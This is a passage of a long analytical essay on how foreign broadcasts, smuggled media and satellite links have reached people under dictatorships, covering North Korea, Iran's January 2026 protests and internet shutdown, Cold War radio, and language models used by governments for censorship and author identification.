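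The Voice of America also lost a television broadcast to North Korea that it had never made public. Under a January 2023 agreement, South Korean border transmitters sent its discussion show *Washington Talk* into the North four times a week. Nobody knows how many people saw it, since legal North Korean televisions receive only state channels.

KBS, South Korea's public broadcaster, supplied most of what remained, at 54 hours a day. The BBC broadcast for 30 minutes on weekdays, and three small private stations added a few hours. One of these, Free North Korea Radio, had five workers, all escapees.

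### Why many frequencies defeat few jammers

As in Hungary in 1956, the government needs a separate jammer for each frequency, while a listener needs only one clear frequency.

The intelligence service's four stations used 15 frequencies, and usually at least one or two got through, according to 38 North's *North Korea retargets radio jamming*. If those were clear because no jammer was available, North Korea was running about 13 jammers against these stations. That many jammers would leave 12 of 25 frequencies clear, but could cover all the frequencies if there were only six, with seven jammers spare to strengthen the noise.

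The cuts therefore also hurt the surviving stations. On 30 July 2025, a few weeks after the intelligence service's stations closed, 38 North observed jamming of both Voice of Freedom and KBS. KBS had previously been jammed much less. South Korean officials later said that North Korea had stopped jamming South Korean broadcasts, but they may have meant only the stations that had closed.

### The Voice of America in court

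Kari Lake, whom Trump had put in charge of dismantling USAGM, lost a series of court cases in 2026. In early March, Judge Royce Lamberth ruled that she had run the agency unlawfully and voided her actions, including more than 1,000 layoffs (WYSU, 2026). Ten days later, he ordered the agency to bring 1,042 Voice of America employees back from leave (Michigan Public, 2026). The government appealed within days and asked for a stay (Columbia Journalism Review, *Unsilencing Voice of America*, 2026).

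Hong (2026) found in *Taxpayers are still paying $1.6 million a week* that in October the agency was still paying 420 staff a total of $1.6 million a week while keeping them out of work. Katz (2026) reported in *Appeals Court Rules Kari Lake Illegally Fired Voice of America Director* that a federal appeals court ruled unanimously on 10 November that officials had unlawfully tried to fire the station's director, Michael Abramowitz. Only an independent, bipartisan board can approve such a dismissal, according to the Reporters Committee's *Trump administration illegally fired Voice of America director, federal appeals court rules* (2026).

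Some Korean broadcasting had resumed before any of these rulings. Radio Free Asia announced in January 2026 that it would resume its Korean service that month with one original programme a week, according to The Standard's *Radio Free Asia to resume Korean broadcasts to reach North*. On 3 March, Dan Greenall, a Canadian radio enthusiast, heard the Voice of America begin a Korean programme on 9310 kHz at 12:30 a.m. Korean time. His logs on the SWLing Post, a short-wave blog, show a strong signal in South Korea at the end of April. But he lists only one frequency for the Korean programme, which a single jammer could block.

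The court victories protect the station from political dismissals, but they can't quickly restore what it lost. The agency disposed of equipment in 2025 and cannot document what happened to 99% of it. Listeners who found only noise or silence for a year may also have stopped searching for the station.

### Why receiving is safer than sending

Police can't readily trace a radio listener by signal, so they have to search the house, overhear the programme or find an informer. State inspectors register every legal radio and check that its dial is fixed to state stations, so some listeners alter their sets or buy smuggled ones. In 2020 a soldier went to a political prison camp because he had listened to Radio Free Asia on duty and forgotten to turn the dial back.

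A phone emits a radio signal when it sends a message. Two detectors in different places can each measure the direction of that signal, and the phone is where the two lines cross. The newest detectors near the Chinese border can locate a phone to within five metres in three minutes, according to NK Insider. The authorities also appear to use devices that imitate a phone mast, so that nearby phones connect to them and can be identified.

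People make calls anyway, mostly on smuggled Chinese phones. Signals from Chinese masts reach several kilometres into North Korea. An escapee in Seoul can hire a broker, who finds a relative in the North, brings her to a place with a signal and makes the call at an agreed time. Escapees send millions of dollars a year to their families through these brokers.

NK Insider concludes that no existing technology lets an outside organisation talk securely with ordinary North Koreans. Satellite phones transmit detectable signals, and users cannot install apps on the state's phones that pass messages directly between handsets. Smuggled Starlink satellite terminals have helped Iranians get online, but few if any North Koreans have them.

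News from inside North Korea is very hard to broadcast back into the country. In 1980 a Polish striker could telephone Jacek Kuroń's flat and hear about the strike on Radio Free Europe that evening. A North Korean striker would have to reach the border, find a Chinese phone and finish the call before detectors located the phone. Even then, few foreign stations could broadcast the news back.

### Changed minds but no known protest

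Some escapees credit radio with changing their minds. Kim Ki-sung listened to South Korean stations for a decade before fleeing in 1999, and learned that the South could afford to lend money to the Soviet Union and had enough cars for traffic jams. Paek Yosep was shocked to hear about anti-government protests in Seoul. Both later worked for organisations that send information to North Koreans, so they have reason to value this work.

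Escapees' stories can't show how many people heard the same programmes and stayed. One escapee told DW she had never listened to foreign radio because it was too dangerous. People also leave because of hunger, family or fear of arrest. Foreign media probably contributed to some defections, but testimony cannot establish how many.

North Koreans have many reasons to protest. More than 40% of them are undernourished, according to Civicus Monitor. Fear explains much of their silence, particularly because the state punishes the families of political offenders. But some people in other dictatorships have protested despite the risk of prison or death.

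Smuggled dramas show viewers that South Koreans live better, but not what their own neighbours think. Drives that take months to reach viewers are also too slow for news of a strike last week or a gathering tomorrow. Radio could provide both kinds of information, but it has few listeners, and most of them listen alone. The dramas may even make life more bearable, as Western entertainment seems to have done in East Germany, though viewers there did not have to hide from the police.

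North Koreans also lack the groups that turned news into action elsewhere. Italian partisans had their brigades, Poles had KOR and the Church, and East Germans had a network of pastors. North Korea bans every independent organisation, and informers make it risky to form a secret one. In June 2026 the police arrested two young men in Pyongsong for watching a South Korean drama after a friend reported them. People who cannot safely watch a film with a friend can hardly ask that friend to join a protest.

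Bribery may weaken protest further, because it gives families who can pay a private way to avoid punishment. A family that has sold its house to free a daughter has strong reasons to avoid attention afterwards. Officers who live on bribes, even those who enjoy the dramas, have little reason to want the law repealed.

Few of the people who send media into North Korea expect a revolt. Lee Young-hyeon, an escapee who in 2025 launched a website and app for North Koreans abroad, said his group did not expect its users to topple the government. *The Need for a New U.S. Information Strategy for North Korea* (Kretchun 2019) proposed a strategy to relieve people's social isolation and improve their lives over the long term.

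Small protests may have happened without the outside world hearing of them. People would have to send news of a strike out of the country by the same dangerous routes as any other message, and news of a strike far from the Chinese border might never get out.

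## A call from abroad during Iran's shutdown of January 2026

At 8 p.m. on 8 January 2026, people across Tehran began to chant against Iran's government from their windows and in the streets. Reza Pahlavi, the son of Iran's last shah, who lives in exile in the United States, had chosen the time. The government began to cut Iran off from the internet at about the same time, and its forces killed thousands of people in the crackdown that followed.

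Iranians had more ways around their government's monopoly on information than North Koreans do. Many watched foreign television in Persian, and some had smuggled satellite terminals that could send video abroad.

### From a bazaar strike to a fixed hour

The protests began on 28 December 2025 in Tehran's Grand Bazaar, after the rial fell to 1.4 million to the dollar. They soon spread to other cities, and Kurdish parties called a strike in the west. By 8 January at least 42 people had died, according to HRANA, a US-based human rights news agency cited in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Internet and phones cut in Iran as protesters heed exiled prince’s call*.

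The protests had no recognised leader. In a video on Instagram, Pahlavi asked Iranians to chant slogans against the government in the streets or from their balconies on Thursday 8 and Friday 9 January. He said he would announce further steps once he had seen the response. DW's *Iran goes dark* (2026) describes this as the first coordinated act of resistance in several days.

Witnesses said people in whole neighbourhoods of Tehran began shouting at the appointed hour. Some shouted "Death to the dictator!" and others "Pahlavi will return!" Thousands were in the streets before communications failed. Marzieh Mohebi, an exiled lawyer from Mashhad, told DW that families there had joined the young people who usually protested. An unnamed European diplomat later put the crowds at 1.5 million in Tehran that night and 5 million nationwide the next day, but nobody could check these figures.

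### How people heard about the call

Instagram users viewed Pahlavi's video more than 80 million times. That count includes repeat views and viewers abroad, so it doesn't show how many of Iran's roughly 90 million people watched. The government bans Instagram, so Iranians can open it only with a VPN, a program that routes their connection through another country. Protesters also posted "We just want to go for a walk" on social media and sent it in private chats.

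The hard-line newspaper *Kayhan* probably helped to publicise the event too. It released a video claiming that security forces would use drones to identify participants. Anyone who saw the threat could infer that the authorities expected a crowd.

Pahlavi's call depended on the internet only until the evening of 8 January. After that, people who knew the hour could take part without it. Because he had named two evenings, those who heard chanting on Thursday could expect more on Friday even if their phones weren't working. But he had left the next steps for later, and by then most of his audience could no longer open Instagram.

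### Why chanting from windows needs no network

Anna has heard about the call but doesn't know whether her neighbours have. At 8 p.m. she opens her window and hears chanting from about thirty flats around the courtyard. She joins in, and she and Ben, on the other side, hear each other. Everyone now knows that the others are angry, and knows that the others have learned this too. The chanting has made their anger common knowledge, as the loudspeaker in the market square did. The government can't prevent this by switching off a network.

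This works because the hour is fixed. If Anna shouted alone at three in the afternoon, Ben might be at work, and an informer could easily tell which window the noise came from. At eight o'clock everyone who knows about the call is listening, and it is hard to pick out one voice among thirty.

The chanting, like the blinking windows in Warsaw in 1982, was better evidence of how many people were involved than chalked Vs. It was still weak evidence that people would march, since shouting from home in the dark is usually safer. Pahlavi had offered the choice of chanting at home or in the street, so people could start on the balcony and judge from the noise whether enough neighbours might come down to the street. It is not known how many people decided this way.

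A chant carries only a few hundred metres, so Anna learns about her own courtyard but nothing about Mashhad. The security forces also knew the hour, and could prepare for crowds in the streets more easily than for people chanting from thousands of homes.

### What the government cut

Nearly all of Iran's international internet traffic passes through one state company, the Telecommunication Infrastructure Company. At 3:12 p.m. on 8 January it began withdrawing the routes for IPv6, a newer addressing system that normally carried less than 1% of the traffic. *From Stealth Blackout to Whitelisting* (Madory, 2026) treats this as an early sign of the shutdown. The main traffic began to fall at 8 p.m., according to Cloudflare's *Shutdowns, power outages, and conflict* (2026), and had almost stopped by 10:15.

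The authorities therefore seem to have been preparing hours before anyone answered Pahlavi's call. That suggests they took the call seriously, but protests had already broken out in many places that day, so it may not have been their only reason.

A country can disappear from the internet by withdrawing the routes that other networks use to find it. Iran did this only partly in 2019 and hardly at all for its main addresses in 2026. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) found that 80% to 88% of the country's address blocks remained visible to the world, while the gateway discarded data sent to them unless the sender was on an approved list.

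Such a list let the government keep its supporters connected. Officials and loyalists had "white SIM cards" with unrestricted access, and the state-aligned news agencies Fars and Tasnim kept posting to Telegram and X throughout the shutdown, according to Filterwatch's *Resilience Amid Isolation in Iran's 2026 Shutdown* (2026).

The authorities also cut text messages, mobile phones and even landlines. At first they shut down the National Information Network, a domestic internet the state had built to keep banks and local apps working without the outside world. Chatham House points out in *Iran's internet shutdown signals a new stage of digital isolation* (2026) that these services had kept running in previous shutdowns, and that VPNs had helped some people reach the internet abroad. Shutdowns make protests harder to organise, but they may also send people outside to find out what is happening.

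Text messages and domestic services returned in mid-January. Broader international access followed from 27 January but was still heavily restricted. On 12 February traffic was 59% of its pre-shutdown level because the authorities let most people reach only approved services.

### Satellite television in, Starlink out

During the blackout, many Iranians learned about the protests from BBC Persian, the Voice of America and Iran International, an opposition channel based in London. Satellite television could show pictures from one city to viewers across the country without passing through the state's gateway, but its viewers could not reply, and the government jammed it. A journalist quoted in Middle East Forum's *Video shows anti-regime momentum building in Iran* (2026) said that only a limited number of Persian broadcasts got through, and that collecting information was extremely difficult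 and getting it back into Iran was even harder.

Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, could carry video in both directions. Users need a terminal, a small dish that exchanges signals with the satellites. Activists had been smuggling terminals into Iran for years. A recent law equates using one with espionage, which can bring the death penalty. The Middle East Forum, an American advocacy group, cites estimates of 40,000 to 50,000 active terminals. That is about one for every 2,000 Iranians, though some owners shared theirs. Filterwatch reports that volunteers connected thousands of people this way.

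The government tried to disable Starlink terminals by jamming GPS, the navigation signal they use to find their position. Amir Rashidi of the Miaan Group, a digital rights organisation, said connections in some areas were losing 80% of their data. At that rate, a short text might get through after several attempts, but a video call would fail. Mahsa Alimardani, an expert on Iranian internet controls, nevertheless thought most independent material reaching the outside world had come through Starlink, according to Newswav's *How Iran is ‘jamming’ Starlink satellites to stop horror of protest crackdown*.

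On 18 January, Google and some messaging services briefly returned, which let a small number of people send detailed accounts abroad. Some circumvention tools also worked for a few users, who shared the settings wherever they could, reportedly even in the comments under officially approved news articles.

Somebody with a Starlink terminal could send video of a protest to London, and a satellite television channel there could broadcast it back to the rest of Iran. But far fewer people could send anything out than in Poland in 1980, so the channels had much less material to choose from and fewer ways to check it.

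### How many people died

The government's first official count, published on 21 January, was 3,117 deaths. By then Iran Human Rights had documented at least 3,428 killings and believed the real number was much higher (*Iran Protests Death Toll*, 2026). An Iranian official told Reuters that at least 5,000 people had died, including 500 members of the security forces. When the UN Human Rights Council met on 23 January, HRANA had verified 4,519 deaths and was reviewing 9,049 more, according to The Times of Israel's *UN rights body condemns Iran’s ‘brutal repression’ of protests, mandates probe* (2026). In February its verified count passed 7,000.

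Other estimates are several times higher. According to Ynet's *Television broadcasts hacked in Iran*, the *Sunday Times* reported that 16,500 to 18,000 protesters had died, citing a medical report that doctors in Iran had leaked through Starlink. *Time*, citing anonymous officials, put the figure above 30,000.

The documented counts are minimums, because the shutdown kept families and hospitals from reporting deaths. The highest estimates may be closer to the truth, but they depend on unnamed people whose methods outsiders could not examine. Even the government's figure is in the thousands. Sara Hossain, chair of the UN's fact-finding mission, also spoke of thousands of deaths, and the mission called the crackdown Iran's deadliest against protesters since the 1979 revolution.

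### Ten minutes on state television

On the evening of 18 January, hackers replaced the programmes on several Iranian state television channels for about ten minutes. They interfered with the channels' transmission through the Badr satellite, which the state broadcaster uses to carry regional stations across the country. Viewers saw two clips of Pahlavi, footage of protests and an appeal to the army and security forces: "Do not turn your weapons on the people." The Independent (2026) reports that the hackers also claimed, without evidence, that some members of the security forces had changed sides.

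The state broadcaster acknowledged a disruption but did not discuss what viewers had seen. A similar intrusion had happened before. According to Iron Mountain Daily News' *Hackers disrupt Iran state TV to support exiled crown prince* (2026), in 1986 the CIA reportedly gave Pahlavi's allies a miniature transmitter, which they used to put him on two Iranian channels for 11 minutes.

The audience in 2026 was probably modest. *From control to collapse* (Abedi, 2026) cites a 2024 survey by a state-run polling agency which found that only 12.5% of Iranians followed the news on state television. Abedi works for Iran International, a rival of the state broadcaster, but the figure comes from a state agency, which had little reason to understate it.

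Those viewers may still have been worth reaching. Soldiers, officials and government supporters who would never choose an opposition channel could see the appeal on the channel they already watched. An officer watching in a barracks would also know that the others in the room had seen it. But the hackers had only ten minutes, the security forces had already crushed most of the protests, and no wave of demonstrations followed.

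### Did the call bring people out?

Pahlavi's call clearly affected when people chanted, because neighbourhoods all over a city would not start at exactly eight o'clock by chance. It is much harder to tell whether the call led more people to protest.

By 8 January the protests had been growing for eleven days. Markets had closed in support, and people in many places were already demonstrating before the hour Pahlavi had set. Shafi, who protested in a Kurdish city, said in The New Arab's *'We don't want a king, we don't want a mullah'* (2026) that foreign channels had reversed the order of events: "People were already out there, and then Pahlavi said something."

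The call could have raised turnout even if it only changed when people protested that Thursday. If 100,000 people in a city would have protested at different times that day anyway, and the call brought them out in the same hour, the crowd at eight o'clock would have looked far bigger than any before it. People who saw it might have joined on Friday. Surprisingly large marches may have raised turnout in this way in Leipzig in 1989.

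Families joined the protests in Mashhad and people in Tehran chanted monarchist slogans, which suggests that Pahlavi brought out some new protesters. But people who chanted for the shah may have been nostalgic for the time before 1979 rather than supportive of his son. Economists could study the BBC's effect in Italy because some towns heard it better than others. Pahlavi's effect is harder to measure because his call spread across Iran within days and the shutdown destroyed much of the evidence of who came out and where.

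### Whom did the foreign channels speak for?

Several protesters told The New Arab that foreign channels had presented a varied uprising as a monarchist one. Hamid, whom security forces shot in the leg with a metal pellet in Tehran on 9 January, said people around him had chanted "We don't want a king, we don't want a mullah." When he watched foreign channels, he saw only people chanting for the monarchy. Shafi said monarchists were hardly visible in his city.

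A channel can give this impression without faking anything. If it receives fifty films and broadcasts only the ten with monarchist slogans, viewers will misjudge the movement. Anna heard her neighbours chant against both shahs and clerics, but on television she sees monarchist crowds in five other cities, so she concludes that her street is unusual. Republicans elsewhere conclude the same about theirs, and each group thinks it is nearly alone. In this case, foreign broadcasts may have spread the kind of mistake they can also correct.

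After the Hungarian uprising of 1956, Radio Free Europe decided to let people inside the country choose when and where to act. In Iran, a politician abroad chose the time, then benefited from coverage that treated him as the movement's leader.

The complaint comes from a handful of people speaking under false names, and Hamid himself said that monarchist slogans were louder than in the protests of 2022. Comparing the films the channels received with those they broadcast would provide better evidence. Almasi's *Iran's internet blackout as media event* (2026) makes the same criticism of some media run by Iranians abroad and mentions reports of a coordinated influence campaign to promote Pahlavi. It also describes commentators abroad who repeated the Iranian government's account while people inside the country could not answer them.

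Each side accused the other of faking evidence. Government supporters dismissed films of the crackdown as old, fake or made with AI, although Almasi says that independent checks consistently confirmed them. State media showed what they called helicopter footage of a huge pro-government rally, but viewers pointed to odd lighting and movement and suspected it had been altered. Abedi reports these doubts but doesn't establish whether they were right.

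### After January

Students began a second wave of protests on 21 February, when the university term started. The protests coincided with memorials for people killed in January, which Iranians traditionally hold forty days after a death. Mourners could work out the date themselves and did not need a broadcast to tell them when to gather.

President Trump had promised in January to come to the rescue if the government killed peaceful protesters, a more explicit promise than any Hungarians had heard from Eisenhower in 1956. The United States and Israel did attack Iran, but not until 28 February, seven weeks after the worst of the killing. The strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and his son Mojtaba succeeded him.

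Within hours of the first strikes, the government shut down the internet again, this time until 26 May. It was the longest shutdown yet documented in Iran. People chanted from rooftops and windows at night, and Pahlavi urged them to continue but to stay at home. Videos showed security forces firing towards the windows, so chanting from home was no longer reliably safe.

The government survived the war. On 17 November, a protest over a deadly bus crash in a western Iranian city turned against the government, and hundreds of people chanted "Death to the dictator," according to Euronews' *Bus crash protest in Iran turns into anti-regime demonstration* (2026).

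## What the eight cases share and where they differ

In January 2026 Iranians heard their neighbours chanting at the hour Reza Pahlavi had named, while years of smuggled films have led to no known mass protest in North Korea. Both governments kill people who defy them, so fear alone doesn't explain the difference. The channels also carried different material, and in some countries people could more easily tell that the message had reached their neighbours.

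| Case | Channel | What it carried | How news got out | How people saw that others had received it | The state's counter-measures | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupied Europe, 1941–42 | BBC radio | News and a call to chalk Vs | Letters that got past the censors | Vs on walls, the tapped rhythm | Punishment, claiming the V for Germany | Vs in many countries, little sign of further action |
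| Italy, 1943–45 | BBC radio | News and coded messages | Partisans' British contacts | Brigade members told each other | Jail, fines, jamming, reprisals | More reprisals when reception improved, probably after more partisan attacks |
| Hungary, 1956 | Radio Free Europe | Rebels' demands, commentary, some military advice | Broadcasts from rebel-held stations | Radios in open windows | Jamming, then Soviet troops | The Soviet army crushed the revolt |
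| Soviet Union, 1968–83 | Typed copies, read back by Radio Liberty | Arrests, trials and camps | Diplomats, travellers and journalists | Readers knew only who gave them a copy and who took the next | Jamming, arrests, threats against bystanders | A network of dissidents, no mass protest |
| Poland, 1976–89 | Radio Free Europe and the underground press | Strike news | Telephone calls to Jacek Kuroń's flat | Talk at work, later evening walks and blinking windows | Cut telephone lines, jamming, martial law | Solidarity, suppressed in 1981 and legal again in 1989 |
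| East Germany, 1989 | West German television | Entertainment and news of the marches | Smuggled videocassettes | Open conversation, visible crowds | Censored domestic news | Mass protests and the opening of the Wall |
| North Korea, since the 2010s | USB drives, memory cards, foreign radio | Mostly dramas, some news | Escapees and risky phone calls | Sharing with trusted friends | Phone software, searches, labour camps, executions | No known mass protest |
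| Iran, January 2026 | Social media, satellite television, Starlink | A time to protest, then footage | Starlink terminals | Neighbours' chanting | Internet shutdown, jamming, shootings | Mass protests, thousands of deaths |

### Six conditions that recur

People in all eight cases received something their government wanted to keep from them. Where a channel also helped them act together, most or all of these conditions held:

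1. The sender is beyond the government's reach. A Polish court sentenced the head of Radio Free Europe's Polish service to death, but could not touch him in Munich. The Soviet *Chronicle*'s editors worked in Moscow, where KGB threats silenced them for more than a year. Even distance does not protect a station completely. According to a conference report from the Hoover Institution, Romania's secret service reportedly paid the terrorist Carlos the Jackal in money and arms to attack Radio Free Europe.

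2. The state does not fully control the receiver. An ordinary East German television could pick up Western channels, and the ruling party gave up tearing down aerials. North Korea's state phones delete foreign files.

3. People inside the country report its news. Polish strikers could telephone Kuroń, but in 1941 the BBC relied heavily on letters and could not tell what had caused the resistance it heard about. Recent exiles can partly fill such a gap. The historian Jordan Baev told the Hoover Institution conference that Radio Free Europe had little influence in Bulgaria while its staff were exiles who had lost touch with the country. It began to make progress in the 1970s, when well-known Bulgarians who knew the communist elite's secrets fled and joined it.

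4. The channel has a record of accuracy. The *Chronicle* printed corrections, while Radio Free Europe wrongly told Hungarians that Imre Nagy had called in Soviet troops. Reporting bad news about one's own side also builds trust. Elena Bashkirova, a former Soviet sociologist, said that Radio Liberty's coverage of Watergate and the Vietnam War did much to convince Soviet listeners that it was reliable.

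5. People can see or hear that others have received the message. Iranians could hear the chanting from their windows. Radio Liberty's listeners in the Soviet Union had no comparable signal.

6. Something limits the state's ability or will to punish. The security forces let the Leipzig march of 9 October 1989 pass, but Iran's fired on protesters.

The first five conditions help people to act, and the sixth largely determines what happens to them when they do. Protesters can sometimes influence the sixth condition. Dispersing 100,000 people in Leipzig would probably have meant a massacre. In Gdańsk in 1980, the local party leader, Tadeusz Fiszbach, wanted to avoid repeating the killings of 1970. Semelin argues that Western television coverage of the strikers put further pressure on the government not to use force.

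Not every condition is necessary. Italian partisans needed no public sign because they could speak to each other. Poland in the summer of 1980 and East Germany in the autumn of 1989 came closest to meeting all six, and protesters in both won major concessions. But East German protests spread no faster where people could watch Western television at home, so protests in a country that meets the conditions can succeed for reasons other than the channel.

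### Why informing, persuading and coordinating came apart

A channel can inform people, persuade them or coordinate them, and it can do any one of these without the other two. It informs people when they learn a fact from it, persuades them when it changes what they want or believe, and coordinates them when it leads each to expect the others to act at the same time and place.

After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in April 1986, information was enough for people to protect themselves, because parents could stop giving their children milk whatever their neighbours did. In a survey cited in the Hoover Institution report, 36% of Soviet respondents had first heard of the accident from Western radio and 28% from Soviet television. The historian Oldřich Tůma said nearly half of Czechoslovaks told pollsters they had taken precautions, such as consuming less milk and fewer vegetables. They had learned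 of these measures from Western media, since their own government gave no health instructions.

People can also vote without first agreeing on a plan. The economist Javier Garcia-Arenas studied Russia's 1991 presidential election, using changes in the ionosphere to estimate where people could hear Radio Liberty. Better reception increased the vote for Boris Yeltsin and reduced support for the communists. This is good evidence that the broadcasts persuaded people, but the state had already set the date and provided the polling stations, and voters could keep their choice secret.

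In Italy, the BBC sent coded messages to people who had already decided to fight. Gagliarducci and colleagues found more violence in towns where neighbouring towns had better reception. Partisans may have passed messages between towns, but reprisals may also have spread across town boundaries. Wartime signal strength did not predict votes in the 1946, 1948 or 1953 elections, though these tests could have missed a sizeable effect.

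By contrast, two North Koreans who watch the same smuggled South Korean drama at different times may both come to despise their government without learning anything about each other. Smuggling in ten times as many dramas might change more minds, but the two would still not know when or where to meet.

### The dispute over the end of communist rule

Western stations informed people throughout the Soviet bloc, but historians and broadcasters disagree about how much this contributed to the collapse of its governments. At a conference described in the Wilson Center's *Broadcasters and historians from both sides of the Iron Curtain assess impact*, Thomas Dine, then president of Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, called the stations' combined impact "overwhelming", while the political scientist Ken Jowitt said it would be a mistake to consider Radio Free Europe decisive.

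The advocates point first to the size of the audience. In the Hoover Institution report, A. Ross Johnson and R. Eugene Parta estimate that Western stations regularly reached close to half the adults in Eastern Europe. The Soviet authorities eventually built some 3,000 jamming transmitters to block about 150 Western transmitter stations. Johnson and Parta had both held senior posts at the American stations, but they also cite people who had worked for the communist governments. Markus Wolf, East Germany's spymaster, considered Radio Free Europe the most effective means of influencing people against the East.

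Listeners also held different opinions from non-listeners. After the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, 22% of Soviet listeners to Western radio approved of the action, compared with 70% of non-listeners. Some of this gap must have existed before they started listening, because Soviet citizens with liberal views listened most. But Western stations reported the incident immediately while Soviet media stayed silent for a week, so the broadcasts probably explain part of the gap.

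The advocates can also argue that radio helped produce the reforms that their critics credit with ending communist rule. Oleg Kalugin, a former head of Soviet foreign counterintelligence, thought Radio Liberty had little influence on ordinary listeners but a great deal on the political elite. After years of hearing its programmes or reading the KGB's transcripts, he said, party members understood that the country needed fundamental change. Polish officials told the political scientist Jane Curry that Radio Free Europe had helped prepare the negotiations of 1989 by giving moderate opposition leaders a hearing during martial law.

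The main difficulty for this view is timing. The American stations began broadcasting in the early 1950s, and communist rule survived for more than three decades afterward. Hungarians had Radio Free Europe when they revolted in 1956, but Soviet tanks defeated them, whereas Mikhail Gorbachev did not send tanks in 1989. Radio Liberty's largest audiences came after Gorbachev ended the jamming, so they were partly a result of his reforms.

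The collapse also reached countries with very different audiences and oppositions. Poland had a mass movement and a large audience for foreign radio. Czechoslovakia jammed Radio Free Europe effectively, and Bulgaria had no credible opposition until the late 1980s. Their communist governments still lost power within months of each other, which suggests a shared cause, such as the change in Soviet policy. Howard Barrell, in an afterword to Semelin's book, writes that Wolf was very probably wrong, and that European communism fell because of its own weaknesses and people's growing resistance to it. Poland's economic crisis and need for Western loans fit this explanation.

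Others give more credit to domestic organisation. The Polish history publisher KARTA writes that by 1988 the threat of strikes was enough to bring about a compromise in Poland, and that the Round Table agreement of April 1989 sent a signal to the rest of Eastern Europe. Organisation and radio may have worked together, since people in neighbouring countries could follow the Polish talks on Western stations.

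Jowitt suspected that listening to foreign broadcasts had helped the governments survive, because people could feel that they were resisting at home without the risk of doing so in public. This might explain why Romanians, who had almost no independent organisations, listened more than other East Europeans. But many Poles listened too, and they still built Solidarity. Listening did not prevent revolt in Romania either, where the government fell in a violent uprising in December 1989.

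A large audience did not prevent repression either. Polish military researchers secretly found that 67% of conscripts listened to Radio Free Europe in 1981, yet the army imposed martial law that December. Poland's leaders followed the broadcasts closely, but Curry found that this did not affect their decisions in major crises. Her finding makes Kalugin's account of the Soviet elite harder to accept without more direct evidence, especially since members of that elite could see for themselves that the economy was failing.

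Soviet policy explains better than radio why communist rule ended in 1989 and not ten years earlier. Radio may help explain why so many people were ready to use the opportunity. The evidence for this is strongest in Poland, where radio carried news between factories and later kept opposition leaders in public view. Broadcasts probably made the opposition larger and better connected, but nobody has shown that communist rule would have lasted much longer without them.

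### Why eight famous cases cannot settle it

Suppose 50 dictatorships have a popular foreign station and 50 do not, and revolts break out in ten of each group. The stations make no difference. But a historian who studies only the famous revolts in which people listened to foreign radio will find a station in all ten cases. The history omits the 40 countries where people listened and did not revolt, and the ten that revolted without a station.

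The eight cases share a weakness. Most are famous because people defied a government and foreign media played a visible part. North Korea is a useful exception, but one extreme dictatorship cannot represent all the quiet years in Bulgaria or Romania. Revolutions spread across Europe in 1848, before radio existed, so a revolt that happened while a foreign station was broadcasting might have happened without it.

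The cases are also not independent. Hungary, Poland and East Germany all depended on decisions in Moscow, and Radio Free Europe changed its rules after 1956. Six conditions that can each be present or absent make 64 possible combinations, and eight cases can cover at most eight of them. The conditions also come from these eight cases, so their fit with the cases does not test them. A fair test would need other countries and periods, chosen without regard to whether anyone rebelled.

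The studies of Italy and East Germany avoid part of this problem because they include towns and counties where nothing happened. But they cannot show whether either country as a whole would have acted differently without any foreign broadcasts.

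## Receivers and hand-copied texts under AI surveillance

Earlier information monopolies leaked partly because the people who opened letters, listened to tapped calls and searched flats got tired, took bribes or came to agree with what they confiscated. AI can now do much of the reading and listening, which makes it far riskier to write, copy or send a forbidden text. AI surveillance makes less difference to someone who listens to a simple radio alone.

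### What human enforcers let through

If an officer can read 200 letters a day, a city where people send a million letters a day needs 5,000 officers to read them all. A government that can't spare that many has to read a sample and concentrate on known suspects. Other people can then write to each other fairly safely, as long as nobody has a reason to look at their letters.

Enforcers also learn what the government is hiding. Vasili Mitrokhin, the KGB archivist whose notes describe the hunt for the Sverdlovsk leaflet writers, secretly copied files for years and took his notes to Britain in 1992. Polish officials leaked documents to Radio Free Europe, and some North Korean officers enjoy the dramas they are supposed to confiscate.

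Software that reads the letters replaces many of these people, and it can limit the discretion of those who remain. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, describes a system that reviews cases for prosecutors in Shanghai. If the system recommends prosecution, a prosecutor who disagrees has to explain why and send a senior official an approval form, which means that an official can no longer quietly let Ben go.

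### Language models as censors in China

Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) describes manual monitoring as slow and struggling to keep up with online conversation. Language models now do much of this monitoring. They can sort a post by its meaning, so avoiding banned words no longer protects the writer.

A leak in 2025 revealed how one such system worked. The files were on an unsecured Baidu server, according to China Media Project's *China's AI Content Dragnet* (2025). They contained 133,000 pieces of content, along with instructions for how a language model should classify and rank them. TechCrunch's *Leaked data exposes a Chinese AI censorship machine* reports that the examples included a complaint about rural poverty and a plea for help against police who were extorting entrepreneurs.

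The human censors whom King and colleagues studied often let criticism stand, but the leaked examples suggest that cheap automated reading lets a government track ordinary grievances too. The examples show what the builders wanted the system to sort, but not what anyone deleted. Automation also has weaknesses, since one badly protected server exposed more material than most human censors could have leaked.

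Ryan and colleagues studied about 100 job advertisements from 2025 to find out what work remained for people. Software could delete obvious violations within seconds, but companies still wanted reviewers with "political acumen" to judge satire, coded language and sudden changes in the party line. Most of the jobs were for recent graduates and typically paid 3,000 to 6,000 yuan ($420 to $840) a month. Reviewers also had to report the software's mistakes for engineers to correct, which helps make the reviewers unnecessary. Language models have improved considerably since then, so companies probably need fewer reviewers now.

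Uyghur and Tibetan posts were harder to censor automatically. Chinese companies had little commercial reason to build good models for a few million speakers, so the government has begun to pay for them. The Human Rights Foundation, which sends flash drives to North Korea, funded the research behind these findings, but much of the evidence comes from documents by Chinese officials and companies.

Platforms can also hide a post without deleting it. Suppose Anna writes that her factory hasn't paid its workers, and the platform shows the post only to her. When nobody replies, she may conclude that nobody shares her grievance, whereas if the post had disappeared, she would have known that a censor thought it dangerous.

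### Naming an anonymous writer

The wording of the Sverdlovsk leaflets gave the KGB only a rough idea of the author's age. Language models can sometimes name an author from wording alone. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues gave models a single text, with no web access or list of candidates, and asked who had written it.

The study's largest test used 15,136 anonymous reviews of papers submitted to a machine-learning conference in 2020. Nobody had published the reviews or the reviewers' names, so the models could not have memorised the answers. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer 55% of the time. It also identified the username behind 31% of recent Reddit comments.

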